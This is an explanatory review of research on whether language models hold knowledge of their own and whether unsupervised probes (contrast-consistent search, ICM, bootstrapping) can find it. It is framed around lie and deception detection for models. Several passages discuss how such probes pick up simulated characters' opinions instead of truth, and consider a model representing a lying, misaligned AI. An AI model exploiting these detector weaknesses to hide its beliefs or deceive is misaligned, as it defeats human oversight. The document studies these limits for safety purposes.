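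The commenter still doubted that anyone could sort the elements after finding them. Some would be true of the world, and others would be shared beliefs or conventions, such as Catholic theology or vampire lore. The network uses both kinds in the same way, by recognising a context and applying what fits. With luck, facts that apply nearly everywhere might be in different layers from those that depend heavily on context, perhaps nearer the middle of the network. But how widely something applies is a poor guide to whether it is true. The idea that vampires avoid sunlight helps to predict the text of thousands of novels, far more text than a correct description of one village's wedding customs would help to predict.

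### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against treating human ability as a ceiling, because a predictor may have to be more capable than whatever produced the text.

One example is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The author of the line "3233, 53, 61" only had to choose two primes and multiply them. A model predicting the line from left to right is given 3233 first and has to factor it. With primes hundreds of digits long, multiplying is still easy, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product on an ordinary computer. Producing a realistic line is much easier, since a network could choose its own primes. But log loss rewards giving a high probability to the primes this author chose, rather than producing a realistic line.

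Ordinary documents have the same asymmetry. A scientific paper's results section reports what happened in an experiment, and a news story reports what happened on a particular day. The writers could observe what happened, but a model given only the methods section has to predict the result. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* illustrates this with a case it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which doctors write up patients with a new disease they don't understand. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever, and the doctor records both. Someone trying to predict the fever from the earlier notes would do best with a theory of the disease.

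Suppose that 60 in every 100 patients with a cough go on to develop a fever. A model that has learned only this rate has an average loss of 0.67 at the word that reports the outcome. If the fever develops in exactly the patients who handled bats in the previous week, and the notes record this, a model that found the rule could bring the loss close to zero. It would then be predicting what doctors write by using a rule that no doctor knew.

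Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to human error. Training rewards a model for predicting errors, which is different from being prone to them. An actress can know someone well enough to play them, mistakes included, without being as error-prone as they are. For example, a child who forgets to carry will write 62 as the product of 17 and 6, and a model that predicts 62 has not failed at multiplication. But the model could predict 62 by running the child's faulty procedure, without computing the correct answer, 102. It also needs the correct procedure if the child sometimes remembers to carry, so the argument is stronger for writers who are partly reliable than for those who always make the same mistake.

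In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky concluded that GPTs are predictors, and neither imitators nor simulators. Reviewers objected that his argument establishes only that the training task is prediction, which leaves open what kind of system the training produces. The simulator view is compatible with the task being prediction. An early statement of that view, quoted in a comment on Yudkowsky's piece, describes the objective as Bayes-optimal conditional inference and uses "simulator" for the resulting model.

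Yudkowsky also called it a "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. Critics replied that this compares a task done perfectly with a task done at an ordinary level. People also predict their sensory input, and predicting it perfectly would take far more than human ability. One defender then made a weaker claim, that the loss keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. The critics accepted this claim, which implies that a network trained on human writing can gain by learning more than the writers knew, but doesn't establish that any particular network has done so.

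### Whether a strong predictor would represent the truth of a sentence

Contrast-consistent search is a method for finding something inside a model that marks sentences as true or false. A model could predict the bat farmer's fever without containing such a marker. One of the method's inventors, who guessed in 2022 that much stronger language models might represent what is actually true, gave reasons to expect one. Language models learn to represent sentiment because it helps them predict the next sentence. Truth should be useful in the same way, since a document that has been accurate so far will probably stay accurate.

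The researcher gives the example of a prompt full of correctly answered questions that are too hard for any human. The model might assign a small but real probability to a truthful, superhuman speaker having written the text, and working out what that speaker would say next would then improve its predictions. Suppose the odds of such a speaker start at one to a million, and each correct answer is a hundred times as likely from that speaker as from a human who is guessing. After three answers the odds are even, and after four they are 100 to 1. This calculation assumes that the model can recognise the answers as correct and that its training, which included no superhuman authors, left it able to assign any probability to one. The researcher put the chance that future models would represent whether such statements are true at 75 to 80%, mostly because it might be easy to get them to do so through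 prompting or changes to their training.

The researcher expected the same model to represent what a human would say, so a search for truth might find that instead. The proposed solution assumed that only a few features behave like truth. A model might regularly represent whether a sentence is true and whether people would think so, but it would have little reason to represent whether Bill Gates would agree unless the prompt mentioned him. An investigator could then list these features and compare them on questions that no human can answer. The feature for human opinion should be near 50/50 on these questions, while the feature for the model's own view should be confident.

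The researcher also had a more basic worry, that a model might have superhuman knowledge and never connect it to language. MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned to play board games at a superhuman level, has concepts that aren't linked to any sentence. A language model could have the same problem, even though it handles only sentences. Suppose the model has found the rule about bats and fevers, and is then given an essay claiming that bats have nothing to do with the disease. The next words depend on what the essayist believes, and the essayist doesn't know the rule. Checking the claim against the model's forecasts wouldn't help predict those words, so training doesn't reward computing whether the claim is true. The information could remain in the part of the network that predicts case notes, where a probe for true sentences would miss it.

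Another researcher thought the hypothesis more likely than not, but was unsure for a similar reason. If a model understands things that people don't, it is unclear why the truth of English sentences about those things should have a simple form in its activations. The success of a search method depends on whether reporting the truth is simpler than using the same knowledge to give the answer with the lowest loss.

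### Ideal predictors and real networks

All these arguments start from what would lower the loss, so they describe an ideal predictor better than an actual network. Even an ideal predictor could assign 0.95 to "empty" by representing the kitchen, by representing the storyteller's beliefs, or by using a long list of patterns in stories about disappointed children. The training target doesn't determine what the network contains, which weakens the case for a world model just as it weakened the case for the simulator view.

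*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job* describes a study in which Anthropic researchers examined how Claude, a post-trained model, predicts where a line of text will break. They found that Claude represents quantities such as the current position in the line as points on curves that wind through a six-dimensional space, and that it compares these quantities by rotating the curves. The network tracks a fact that the text never states, in a form that nobody would have predicted from the training objective. Researchers also look for this kind of hidden state in experiments with board games, where they know exactly what it should be.

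A real network may also fall well short of the ideal. Someone who could factor any number would find the second half of each line on Yudkowsky's web page almost perfectly predictable, but Yudkowsky acknowledged that GPT would obviously fail with primes of any significant size. A network must produce each token in a fixed number of steps, set by its layers, even when the writer spent hours on the sentence. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that even a very advanced system would have a mostly coherent Bayesian model of the world. Computing the probabilities for such a model, even approximately, is at least NP-hard, so no known method stays practical as the problem grows. They suspect that a superintelligence able to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else would be easier to build than one with mostly coherent beliefs.

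Limited capacity has mixed implications for the dispute. One defender of the simulator view notes that a human brain has around 10¹⁴ synapses while language models had at most about 10¹² parameters, so their simulations of people must be rough. With fewer parameters, a model gains more from storing each fact once and sharing it between the speakers it simulates. But it also has to leave more out, and training puts the least pressure on it to keep facts that rarely affect its predictions. If a fact affects one token in a billion, and learning it raises that token's probability from 5% to 95%, the average loss falls by only about three billionths. An unnoticed cause of a rare disease could easily be such a fact.

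## The case that a model's own knowledge cannot be told apart from that of simulated characters

Even if a base model has worked out something that no writer knew, an investigator still has to find it among everything else the network represents, including the beliefs of the speakers it simulates. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the kinds of method proposed so far can do this. Their objection would apply even to a model with knowledge of its own, because the beliefs of many simulated characters might also have all the properties that investigators search for.

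They came to this view through contrast-consistent search (CCS), which they had hoped to use to build a deception detector.

### How contrast-consistent search works

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to answer yes-no questions without using a model's output or any human labels. A model trained on human writing can repeat human errors in its output, and human labels can be wrong. They relied on the logical rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

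The method starts with a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether cats are mammals. For each question $q_i$, the investigator writes a contrast pair of texts, $x_i^+$ ending with the answer "Yes" and $x_i^-$ ending with "No". The investigator then runs the network on both texts and records its activations at the last token, $\phi(x_i^+)$ and $\phi(x_i^-)$.

The activations differ for two obvious reasons. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one text is true and the other false. To get rid of the difference in wording, CCS subtracts from each group its own average:

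$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-.$$

After this normalisation, the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts no longer form two separate clusters. CCS then trains a linear probe, $p(x) = \sigma(\theta\cdot\tilde\phi(x) + b)$, whose output should be the probability that the text is true. There are no labels to train it on, so the probe minimises

$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big).$$

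The squared difference is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make it zero by assigning 0.5 to every answer, so the other term rewards confidence by being small only when at least one probability is near zero. If a probe assigns 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. For 0.5 and 0.5 it is 0.25, and for 0.9 and 0.9 it is 1.45.

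The final answer averages $p(x_i^+)$ and $1 - p(x_i^-)$, which gives 0.85 in the first case. But the loss doesn't determine whether a high number means true or false. A probe that gives 1 to every false statement and 0 to every true one has zero loss, just like a perfect truth probe. Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading of the probe was more accurate.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested six models on ten datasets of two-choice questions, including the sentiment of film reviews, the topics of news stories and the endings of short stories. The averages leave out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. The other five models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after an adjustment that made both answers equally common. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) was right 71.2% of the time and a probe trained on labels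 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between the models' own answers and the probe. GPT-J was the only base model of the six, meaning it was trained just to predict the next token. Its own answers were right 56.0% of the time, compared with 61.7% for CCS and 78.1% for the labelled probe.

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by beginning each prompt with several questions and wrong answers. A model that imitates its context might then give more wrong answers, even if its activations still reflected the right ones. The change didn't affect most of the models, but it lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. UnifiedQA had further training on question answering. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

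This looks like knowledge that a model has but does not output. However, Burns and colleagues say in a footnote that models behaved similarly when the opening questions had correct answers, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. CCS was also robust only in UnifiedQA's encoder, the part of the network that reads the prompt. In the decoder, which produces the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. Because UnifiedQA is not a base model, the result doesn't show that a base model has knowledge it does not output.

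Another of their results raised doubts about the role of logical consistency in CCS. They subtracted one half of each contrast pair from the other and took the first principal component, the direction along which these differences vary most. This method ignores consistency, but it scored 70.1%, only about a point less than CCS.

### Any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the loss

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss can't single out knowledge. Let $h$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, for whatever reason. It might give 1 to questions that begin with "What" and 0 to all others. Define a probe by

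$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i).$$

The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero, the lowest possible value. The averaged answer is $\tfrac{1}{2}\big[h(q_i) + 1 - (1 - h(q_i))\big] = h(q_i)$, so the probe's answer depends only on whether the question begins with "What".

A second theorem covers probes with a loss above zero. It uses a slightly altered confidence term that treats outputs near 0 and near 1 alike. Any probe can be made to sort the questions in any other way, with no change in its loss, by replacing both of its outputs, $p$, with $1-p$ on each question where the two sortings disagree. So a low loss is never evidence for one set of answers over another.

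To test whether this happens in practice, Farquhar and colleagues used their standard task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Each contrast pair had one text ending in "positive" and one ending in "negative". They then added a meaningless word to the end of both texts in each pair, "banana" in half of the pairs and "shed" in the other half, regardless of the review. The table compares a detector that only checks for "banana" with the probe that the theorem describes.

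| Added word | Label in the text | Plain banana detector | Probe from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| banana | positive | 1 | 1 |
| banana | negative | 1 | 0 |
| shed | positive | 0 | 0 |
| shed | negative | 0 | 1 |

The plain detector gives the same output for both halves of a pair, so its consistency term is 1, the worst possible value. The other probe always gives opposite outputs and has a loss of zero. Combining its two outputs for a pair into one prediction gives 1 for "banana" and 0 for "shed". The probe computes an exclusive or, giving 1 when either the added word is "banana" or the label is "negative", but not both.

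A truth probe has the same form. If "banana" means that the review is positive and "shed" means that it is negative, the right-hand column is 1 exactly when the label fits the review. Normalisation subtracts the average for each label, which removes the difference between "positive" and "negative" labels. It doesn't remove the pattern in the right-hand column, which has a 1 and a 0 for each label and so has the same average for both.

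On the base model Chinchilla, probes built with CCS, principal components and k-means (which sorts the differences into two clusters) often detected the added word instead of the review's sentiment. T5-11B, an older model without instruction tuning, gave similar results but with lower accuracy. Its instruction-tuned relative T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected, although some of its CCS probes also learned the added word. The effect also depended on the task. When Chinchilla classified topics, principal components and k-means mostly found the right answer despite the extra words.

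The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not that they can be linear. If activations had directions only for the added word and the label, no straight line could separate the 1s from the 0s in the right-hand column. The network would need a further direction for the combination of the two. A reader who had plotted many sets of true and false statements said they had never noticed such a direction and would be very surprised if networks had them in general. A member of the DeepMind team replied that unpublished plots showed such directions, and guessed that networks represent these combinations because doing so makes later computations easier, but did not claim that networks always do this.

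*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes sorting the contrast pairs into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. Among the banana pairs, every text with a "positive" label has a 1 in the right-hand column, so subtracting the cluster's average removes the distraction. But if the clusters separated positive reviews from negative ones, the same subtraction would remove the information about the correct answer. The method therefore works only if the most obvious groups in the data are unrelated to the answer.

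### Alice and the literal professor

Because an added word is an artificial distraction and the worry about simulated characters concerns opinions, Farquhar and colleagues introduced a character called Alice, whose opinion of each film review was positive or negative regardless of what the review said. With a single sentence giving her opinion, the methods detected her opinion most of the time on both Chinchilla and T5-11B. On the instruction-tuned T5-FLAN-XXL, the researchers used five such sentences to get a comparable effect, and even then CCS detected her opinion in some runs and the review's sentiment in others.

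These probes may not have found a belief. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same results by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the text. The prompt also described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. Her opinion was therefore a good prediction of the next word, and the probes may have found the base model's prediction.

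The main experiments used layer 30 of Chinchilla's 80, but Alice's opinion influenced the probes at every layer the team tried. This makes it harder to read off a pooled opinion halfway through the network simply by running CCS there. A probe trained on labels did well in all of the team's experiments, so the activations did contain the correct answer, but it wasn't the most prominent feature in them.

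A subtler version of the experiment never stated Alice's answer to the question being asked. Chinchilla had to identify the topic of a text, and half of the texts were about companies. The prompt explained that Alice was an anti-capitalist who avoided saying "company", and it gave examples in which she classified other topics correctly and companies incorrectly. Farquhar and colleagues trained CCS 50 times from different random starting points. Almost half of the resulting probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies, while accuracy on the other topics stayed high. Matching words can't explain this, because the prompt didn't contain Alice's answer for the text being classified.

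However, the effect was limited. Principal components and k-means still classified companies accurately, although plots of the activations showed a grouping by Alice's opinion that these methods might have detected. T5-FLAN-XXL was accurate with and without the anti-capitalist Alice. On T5-11B, the CCS probes seemed to have learned mainly whether a text was about a company, regardless of the prompt.

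In the last of these experiments, which involved no distraction, Farquhar and colleagues ran the methods on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, with three prompts. The default prompt gave a question and an answer and asked whether the answer was true. The second described a Professor Smith who had instructions to take each question literally, check the answer carefully and avoid common myths. The third gave the same instructions without mentioning the professor. On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the default prompt and better with either of the others, especially for principal components and k-means. On T5-11B, the methods mostly did no better than chance.

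The team argues that instructions to read literally shouldn't affect a method that detects what a model knows. But Burns and colleagues had said that CCS works only if the model actively evaluates whether the text is true, and a base model may not need to do this to continue a quiz. The professor's instructions might cause it to. So the prompt may have changed whose opinion the probe found, or it may have led the model to evaluate truth when it otherwise wouldn't have. In either case, an investigator would have to choose a prompt without knowing which one brings out the model's own view.

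One experiment tried to show CCS probes detecting a more natural opinion, but it failed. The team wrote statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, and expected the probes to match the beliefs of people with that stance. Instead, they got many inconsistent probes with low accuracy. They called the results messy and lowered their confidence in the hypothesis only somewhat, to about 90–95%, with one member at 75%. They were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to be directly useful for aligning AI systems, and about 70% confident that unsupervised consistency-based methods in general were unlikely to be.

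### How many consistent believers a network contains

One inventor of CCS hoped that only a few features behave like truth, and proposed a way to list them. An investigator could find one feature with a low loss, then search for another that is uncorrelated with it, and continue until none remained. The inventor expected two to eight candidates, but thought that even 1,024 would not be much worse, since ten more yes-or-no facts would be enough to choose among them.

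The theorem makes this search harder than it sounds. There are more than a million ways to sort 20 questions into two groups, and every one of them can have a loss of zero, so the list can be short only if the network's activations represent few of these groupings. Farquhar and colleagues expect them to represent many, because it helps in predicting internet text to represent what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, along with various superstitions. Networks can also store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. Some features might appear only with certain prompts, so no single search would list them all.

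They also argue that stricter consistency rules wouldn't solve the problem. A method could check conjunctions as well as negations, so that a probe could not rate "the vault is locked and the diamond is inside" as more likely than "the vault is locked". But a sensible character's beliefs would pass that test too, and more capable models can simulate better characters, who will make fewer logical mistakes.

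Limiting the search to superhuman knowledge might not help either, because the simulated characters need not be human. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a very capable system that represents an agent almost identical to itself but wrong about the one point under investigation. A system might represent such an agent because working out what would follow if you were wrong is an ordinary part of careful reasoning. The same inventor had considered a difficult case in which the model also represents what a misaligned AI would say, and suggested that a liar has to keep track of its lies, so its departures from the truth should be easier to predict from its own representations. But this would not expose an agent that is merely mistaken, because it has no lies to track.

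The DeepMind team acknowledged that they might be wrong. They found it moderately plausible that a language model running an agent stores that agent's own knowledge differently from other agents' knowledge. If so, an investigator could look for the difference in how the network works instead of in the logic of its beliefs. The team tried to think of a way to do this but could not. They added that such a search would be less likely to succeed if language models only simulate characters, since there would then be no special agent whose knowledge had to be stored differently.

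### What would make a belief the model's own

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) take a philosophical approach to the same problem, asking whether language models have beliefs and how anyone could measure them. A shorter version, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, opens with two children arguing about an AI. One is amazed that it has learned what water is by reading, and the other replies that it understands only how words relate to each other. The version published in *Philosophical Studies* rejects several recent arguments that language models cannot have beliefs and treats the question as empirical.

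Levinstein and Herrmann then assumed for the sake of argument that models do have beliefs. They tested two ways of finding them, CCS and a probe trained on labelled statements, on LLaMA 30b, a base model from Meta. Both failed to generalise in very basic ways, and the CCS probes sometimes learned features that had no correlation with truth. They argue that this was to be expected, because consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has found the truth.

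Someone who thinks the Earth is flat can have consistent beliefs if they reason carefully from that premise. ARC's informal criteria for knowledge therefore require more than consistency. A feature must correlate robustly with a fact and lower the model's loss because of that correlation. CCS checks neither condition, since it never compares the probe's output with the facts or changes the feature to see whether the model's predictions change.

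Adding both checks would exclude the banana probe and the flat-Earther, but probably not a simulated geographer. A geographer's beliefs are accurate, and a model needs them to predict what geographers write. An investigator would want further evidence before calling these beliefs the model's own, such as evidence that the model uses the same feature whoever is speaking. Labelled examples can't provide this by themselves. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, people can label what they know, or what they think the model knows, but they have no well-defined procedure for labelling what it actually knows.

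If a model's own knowledge can't be told apart from that of the characters it simulates, this matters even to someone who only wants correct predictions and doesn't care whose they are. Two simulated experts might agree on every question that people can check but disagree on an important one that they can't check.

### Searching for labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), that uses a much stronger test than negation. It looks for a set of labels that a base model can easily predict from one another.

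Suppose someone labels four claims "true" or "false": that honesty is more harmless than lying, that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests, and the reverse of each. Logic requires each claim to have the opposite label from its reverse, which still leaves four possible labellings. If a prompt shows a base model that "honesty is more harmless than lying" is labelled "true", the model will expect the claim about correct code to be labelled "true" as well. Labels that fit one concept make each other easier for the model to predict, whereas labels that rate both honesty and cheating as more harmless do not.

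For examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ in a dataset $D$, the score is

$$U(D) = \alpha\sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D\setminus (x_i,y_i)\big) - I(D).$$

The sum measures how well the base model predicts each label when its prompt contains all the others. The penalty $I(D)$ counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other, and $\alpha$, usually between 20 and 50, sets the balance between the two terms. Without the penalty, the search could get a high score by giving every example the same label.

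There are too many possible labellings to check them all, so ICM starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the base model assigns the highest probability, resolves any contradictions and recalculates the score. If the score rises, it keeps the change. If the score drops by an amount $d$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ falls from 10 towards 0.01 during the search. This lets the search escape from a bad start early on, while later it rejects almost every change that lowers the score.

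Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 base models on the resulting labels, using the 8-billion-parameter model for mathematics and the 70-billion-parameter model for the other tasks. The table compares these models with models fine-tuned on the datasets' own labels and with CCS probes.

| Task | ICM labels | Dataset labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
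| Judging answers to TruthfulQA questions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

The Alpaca labels came from one human annotator per example, and the model trained without them did better. For a harder test, Wen and colleagues chose a task that people do poorly. The model had to decide which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, was more likely to be the man's. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time. ICM reached 79.7%, close to the 80.5% the model achieved with correct labels.

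The gender result counts against the idea that these methods can only report what a human reader would say, because a method that did so would have scored about 60%. But it doesn't count against the simulator view, because gender, like a first language, is something each blogger knew about themselves. The advantage of ICM may also be smaller than it first seemed. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues repeated the task in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* and found that the base model was right about 75% of the time without any examples, compared with about 65% in the earlier work.

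Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. Simple alternatives did nearly as well as the published figures. One of them, bootstrapping, prompts the model for labels, then prompts it again with those labels as examples. On the mathematics task and on Alpaca, removing contradictions from the model's first answers and training on the result was almost enough by itself.

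On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule leaked information about the correct labels. It grouped answers that had the same label in the dataset, so all the wrong answers to some questions had to receive the same label. If one of them was obviously false, the model could label the others correctly without knowing anything about them.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains ICM, bootstrapping and debate between models as ways of finding behaviour that is jointly likely under the pretrained model. This amounts to choosing the labels that the model can describe most briefly. That gives good reason to expect labels that predict one another to be sensible, because the model has learned from an enormous amount of text, but also reason to expect them to follow whichever concept is easiest for the model to apply.

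Suppose that truth and popular belief agree on 90 of 100 claims and differ on the other 10. Both label the claims consistently, and the model predicts the shared 90 labels equally well under each. If it gives each of the remaining labels a probability of 0.7 when they follow popular belief and 0.6 when they follow the truth, popular belief scores higher by 10 × ln(0.7/0.6) ≈ 1.5 before multiplying by $\alpha$. If the two probabilities were swapped, the truth would score higher by the same amount. The score measures which idea is easier for the model to apply, so neither result shows which one the model "believes".

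Wen and colleagues acknowledge that ICM can find only concepts that are salient to the model. They demonstrated this with an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, which ICM did no better than chance at finding. A fact that no writer knew might be just as hard to find, even if the network used it, while a widespread human mistake could be very easy to find. Shrivastava and colleagues likewise see no strong reason to expect their simple methods to bring out superhuman knowledge where people share a consistent, prominent but false belief.

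### Stress tests on base models

Some of the same researchers built datasets to test this weakness for *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). They tested CCS, principal components and bootstrapping on Llama 3.1 models with no post-training, choosing bootstrapping as a substitute for ICM that takes less compute. They also tested probes trained on easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, hoping the probes would also work on harder questions.

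One test gave the 8-billion-parameter model a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem, and said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing the tense by less than 2. A stated opinion therefore affected accuracy much more than a difference in style did, as Alice's opinion had in Chinchilla. This time, it also affected methods that use the model's answers instead of its activations.

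Most methods sorted the political claims by political leaning instead of truth. This is closer to the natural example that the DeepMind team had failed to produce, because nobody had inserted an opinion. Combining many principal components avoided the mistake on these claims, but it didn't help with a set of online comments. The prompt there asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, and the combined probes still responded at least as much to whether it was toxic. Political leaning is not quite the same as a simulated character's belief, but the result shows that methods can pick up a prominent human attitude instead of truth even when the experimenter hasn't inserted one.

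Canavan and colleagues also varied the mix of safe and malicious training examples. An investigator looking for malicious computer commands would usually have many safe examples and very few malicious ones. The researchers scored each method by how often it ranked a random safe sequence of commands above a random malicious one, where 0.5 is chance. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method scored above 0.75 except the probe trained on easy statements about numbers, which scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 on the smaller one.

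The last test mixed mathematics problems with political value judgments, which have no agreed answer. A good method should give confident predictions on the mathematics and uncertain ones on the politics. Some methods ranked the mathematical solutions well, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods gave much more confident predictions on the mathematics than on the value judgments. Bootstrapping ended up classifying every politically liberal answer as correct.

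This matters for the plan to recognise a model's own beliefs by their confidence on questions that no human can answer. If a method can be confident about questions that have no factual answer, its confidence is weak evidence that the model knows anything. Canavan and colleagues could catch these failures because they had reference labels. The questions for which people most want such a method would have no labels, so the failures could go unnoticed.

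## Whether next-token prediction makes a model track the truth: controlled experiments

Nobody can list everything in the training text of a model like Chinchilla, so if a probe finds a feature that resembles truth, it is hard to say whether the feature reflects the facts, popular opinion or a style of writing. Researchers can avoid this problem by training small networks from scratch on artificial text. They write the data themselves, so they know which statements are false, who produced each statement and what hidden situation lies behind it.

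### The truth co-occurrence hypothesis

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why networks trained without truth labels develop truth directions, which are directions in activation space that separate true statements from false ones. They proposed that true statements in ordinary text tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones (the truth co-occurrence hypothesis). For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A network that represents the first claim as false can therefore raise the probability of the word "flat".

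They looked for this pattern in 2,913 articles from MAVEN-FACT, a collection in which each event has a label for whether it happened. They describe the articles as news. Of the events with a definite label, 2.09% were "certain-false". If the labels were independent, two events from the same article would both be certain-false in 0.044% of cases. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high. The share of certain-false events also varied 23% more between articles than it would by chance.

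These figures show that reports of things that didn't happen cluster together, but not that false claims do. As Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) explain in *MAVEN-Fact*, the annotators judged events only by what the text says, so "certain-false" marks an event that the article reports as not having happened. A perfectly accurate article about a cancelled festival could contain a dozen such events. The hypothesis that false claims cluster is still plausible, since a conspiracy website surely has more errors per page than an encyclopedia, but this corpus doesn't test it.

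### How much the truth of the context is worth

Ravfogel and colleagues built the hypothesis into artificial data to see what would follow if it were true. Each training example has four tokens, $x\;y\;x'\;y'$, which stand for two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". Every subject $x$ has one correct attribute, $g(x)$. With probability $\rho$, both attributes in an example are correct. Otherwise, both are random draws from the set $A$ of all attributes.

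Suppose that a network has memorised all the correct attributes but ignores whether the first pair was correct. Its best prediction for the last token is

$$\Pr(y'=g(x')) = \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{|A|},$$

with a probability of $(1-\rho)/|A|$ for each wrong attribute. If there are many attributes, the average log loss on this token is approximately

$$L_{\text{ignore}} \approx -\rho\ln\rho-(1-\rho)\ln\frac{1-\rho}{|A|}.$$

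A network that checks the first pair can do better. If the pair is correct, the example is almost certainly a truthful one, because a random attribute is correct only once in $|A|$ draws. The network can then predict $g(x')$ with a loss close to zero. If the pair is wrong, the last attribute is random and the lowest possible loss is $\ln|A|$. The average is

$$L_{\text{use}} \approx (1-\rho)\ln|A|.$$

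Subtracting this from the other loss removes the terms in $|A|$ and leaves the binary entropy of $\rho$:

$$L_{\text{ignore}}-L_{\text{use}} \approx H(\rho) = -\rho\ln\rho-(1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho).$$

Checking the first pair lowers the average loss by 0.69 for $\rho=0.5$, 0.50 for $\rho=0.8$ and 0.056 for $\rho=0.99$. The reduction is largest when true and false examples are equally common, because the network would otherwise be most uncertain then. At $\rho=0.99$, checking still lowers the loss on each false example by about 4.6, but only one example in a hundred is false.

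A model gains much less from tracking truth in real text, because one false statement doesn't guarantee that the next will be false. If we take the MAVEN-FACT figures at face value, knowing one event's label would lower the loss on another's by only about 0.0002, compared with 0.10 if the two labels always matched. The total benefit could be larger in a long document, which has many earlier statements to learn from, but the artificial data represent the most favourable case.

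### Memorising first, then separating true from false

In their main experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a network with a single attention layer on 512 subjects and 512 attributes, with $\rho=0.99$. It learned in two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches, it memorised the correct attributes and gave them a probability close to 1. It did this even when the first pair was false, although the last attribute was then random and could not be predicted with confidence.

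The truth direction appeared much later, after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. A linear probe at the second subject then abruptly began to distinguish true first pairs from false ones. At about the same time, the network began to assign a lower probability to the memorised attribute after a false pair. This order makes sense because a network can't detect that "Rome" is the wrong capital of France until it has stored "Paris".

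A simplified version of the network shows how the direction can arise. The network adds together a contribution from the subject and one from the attribute. Much of the two contributions cancels out for "capital of France" and "Paris" but not for "capital of France" and "Rome", so the resulting activation vector is longer after the false pair. Normalisation then divides the vector by its length. Suppose the squared length is 2 after a true pair and 6 after a false one. A component that was 1 in both cases becomes 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 after the true pair and 1/√6 ≈ 0.41 after the false one, and a linear probe can separate these values. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that no linear probe could separate true pairs from false ones in this network before normalisation. Normalisation also makes the prediction of the last attribute sharper after a true pair.

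The truth direction appeared later when false examples were rarer, but it still appeared when only one example in a thousand was false. In the networks that learned all their parameters, it failed to appear only when there were no false examples. The researchers also trained networks of two, five and nine layers on English sentences about simple facts, such as where someone works. They again paired each sentence with another of the same truth value, and training went through the same two phases.

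### Signs of the same process in pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues then looked for similar behaviour in Llama 3 8B, a base model judging by its name. They asked it to complete sentences about which language a person speaks. The probability of the correct language was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones. A linear classifier separated true from false sentences with more than 95% accuracy in the middle and last layers. The researchers also computed a truth direction, the difference between the average activations for true and false sentences, and added three times this difference to the activations at layer 11. This tended to make the correct answer more likely, even after a false context. The truth direction therefore affected the model's predictions, which a successful probe alone can't show.

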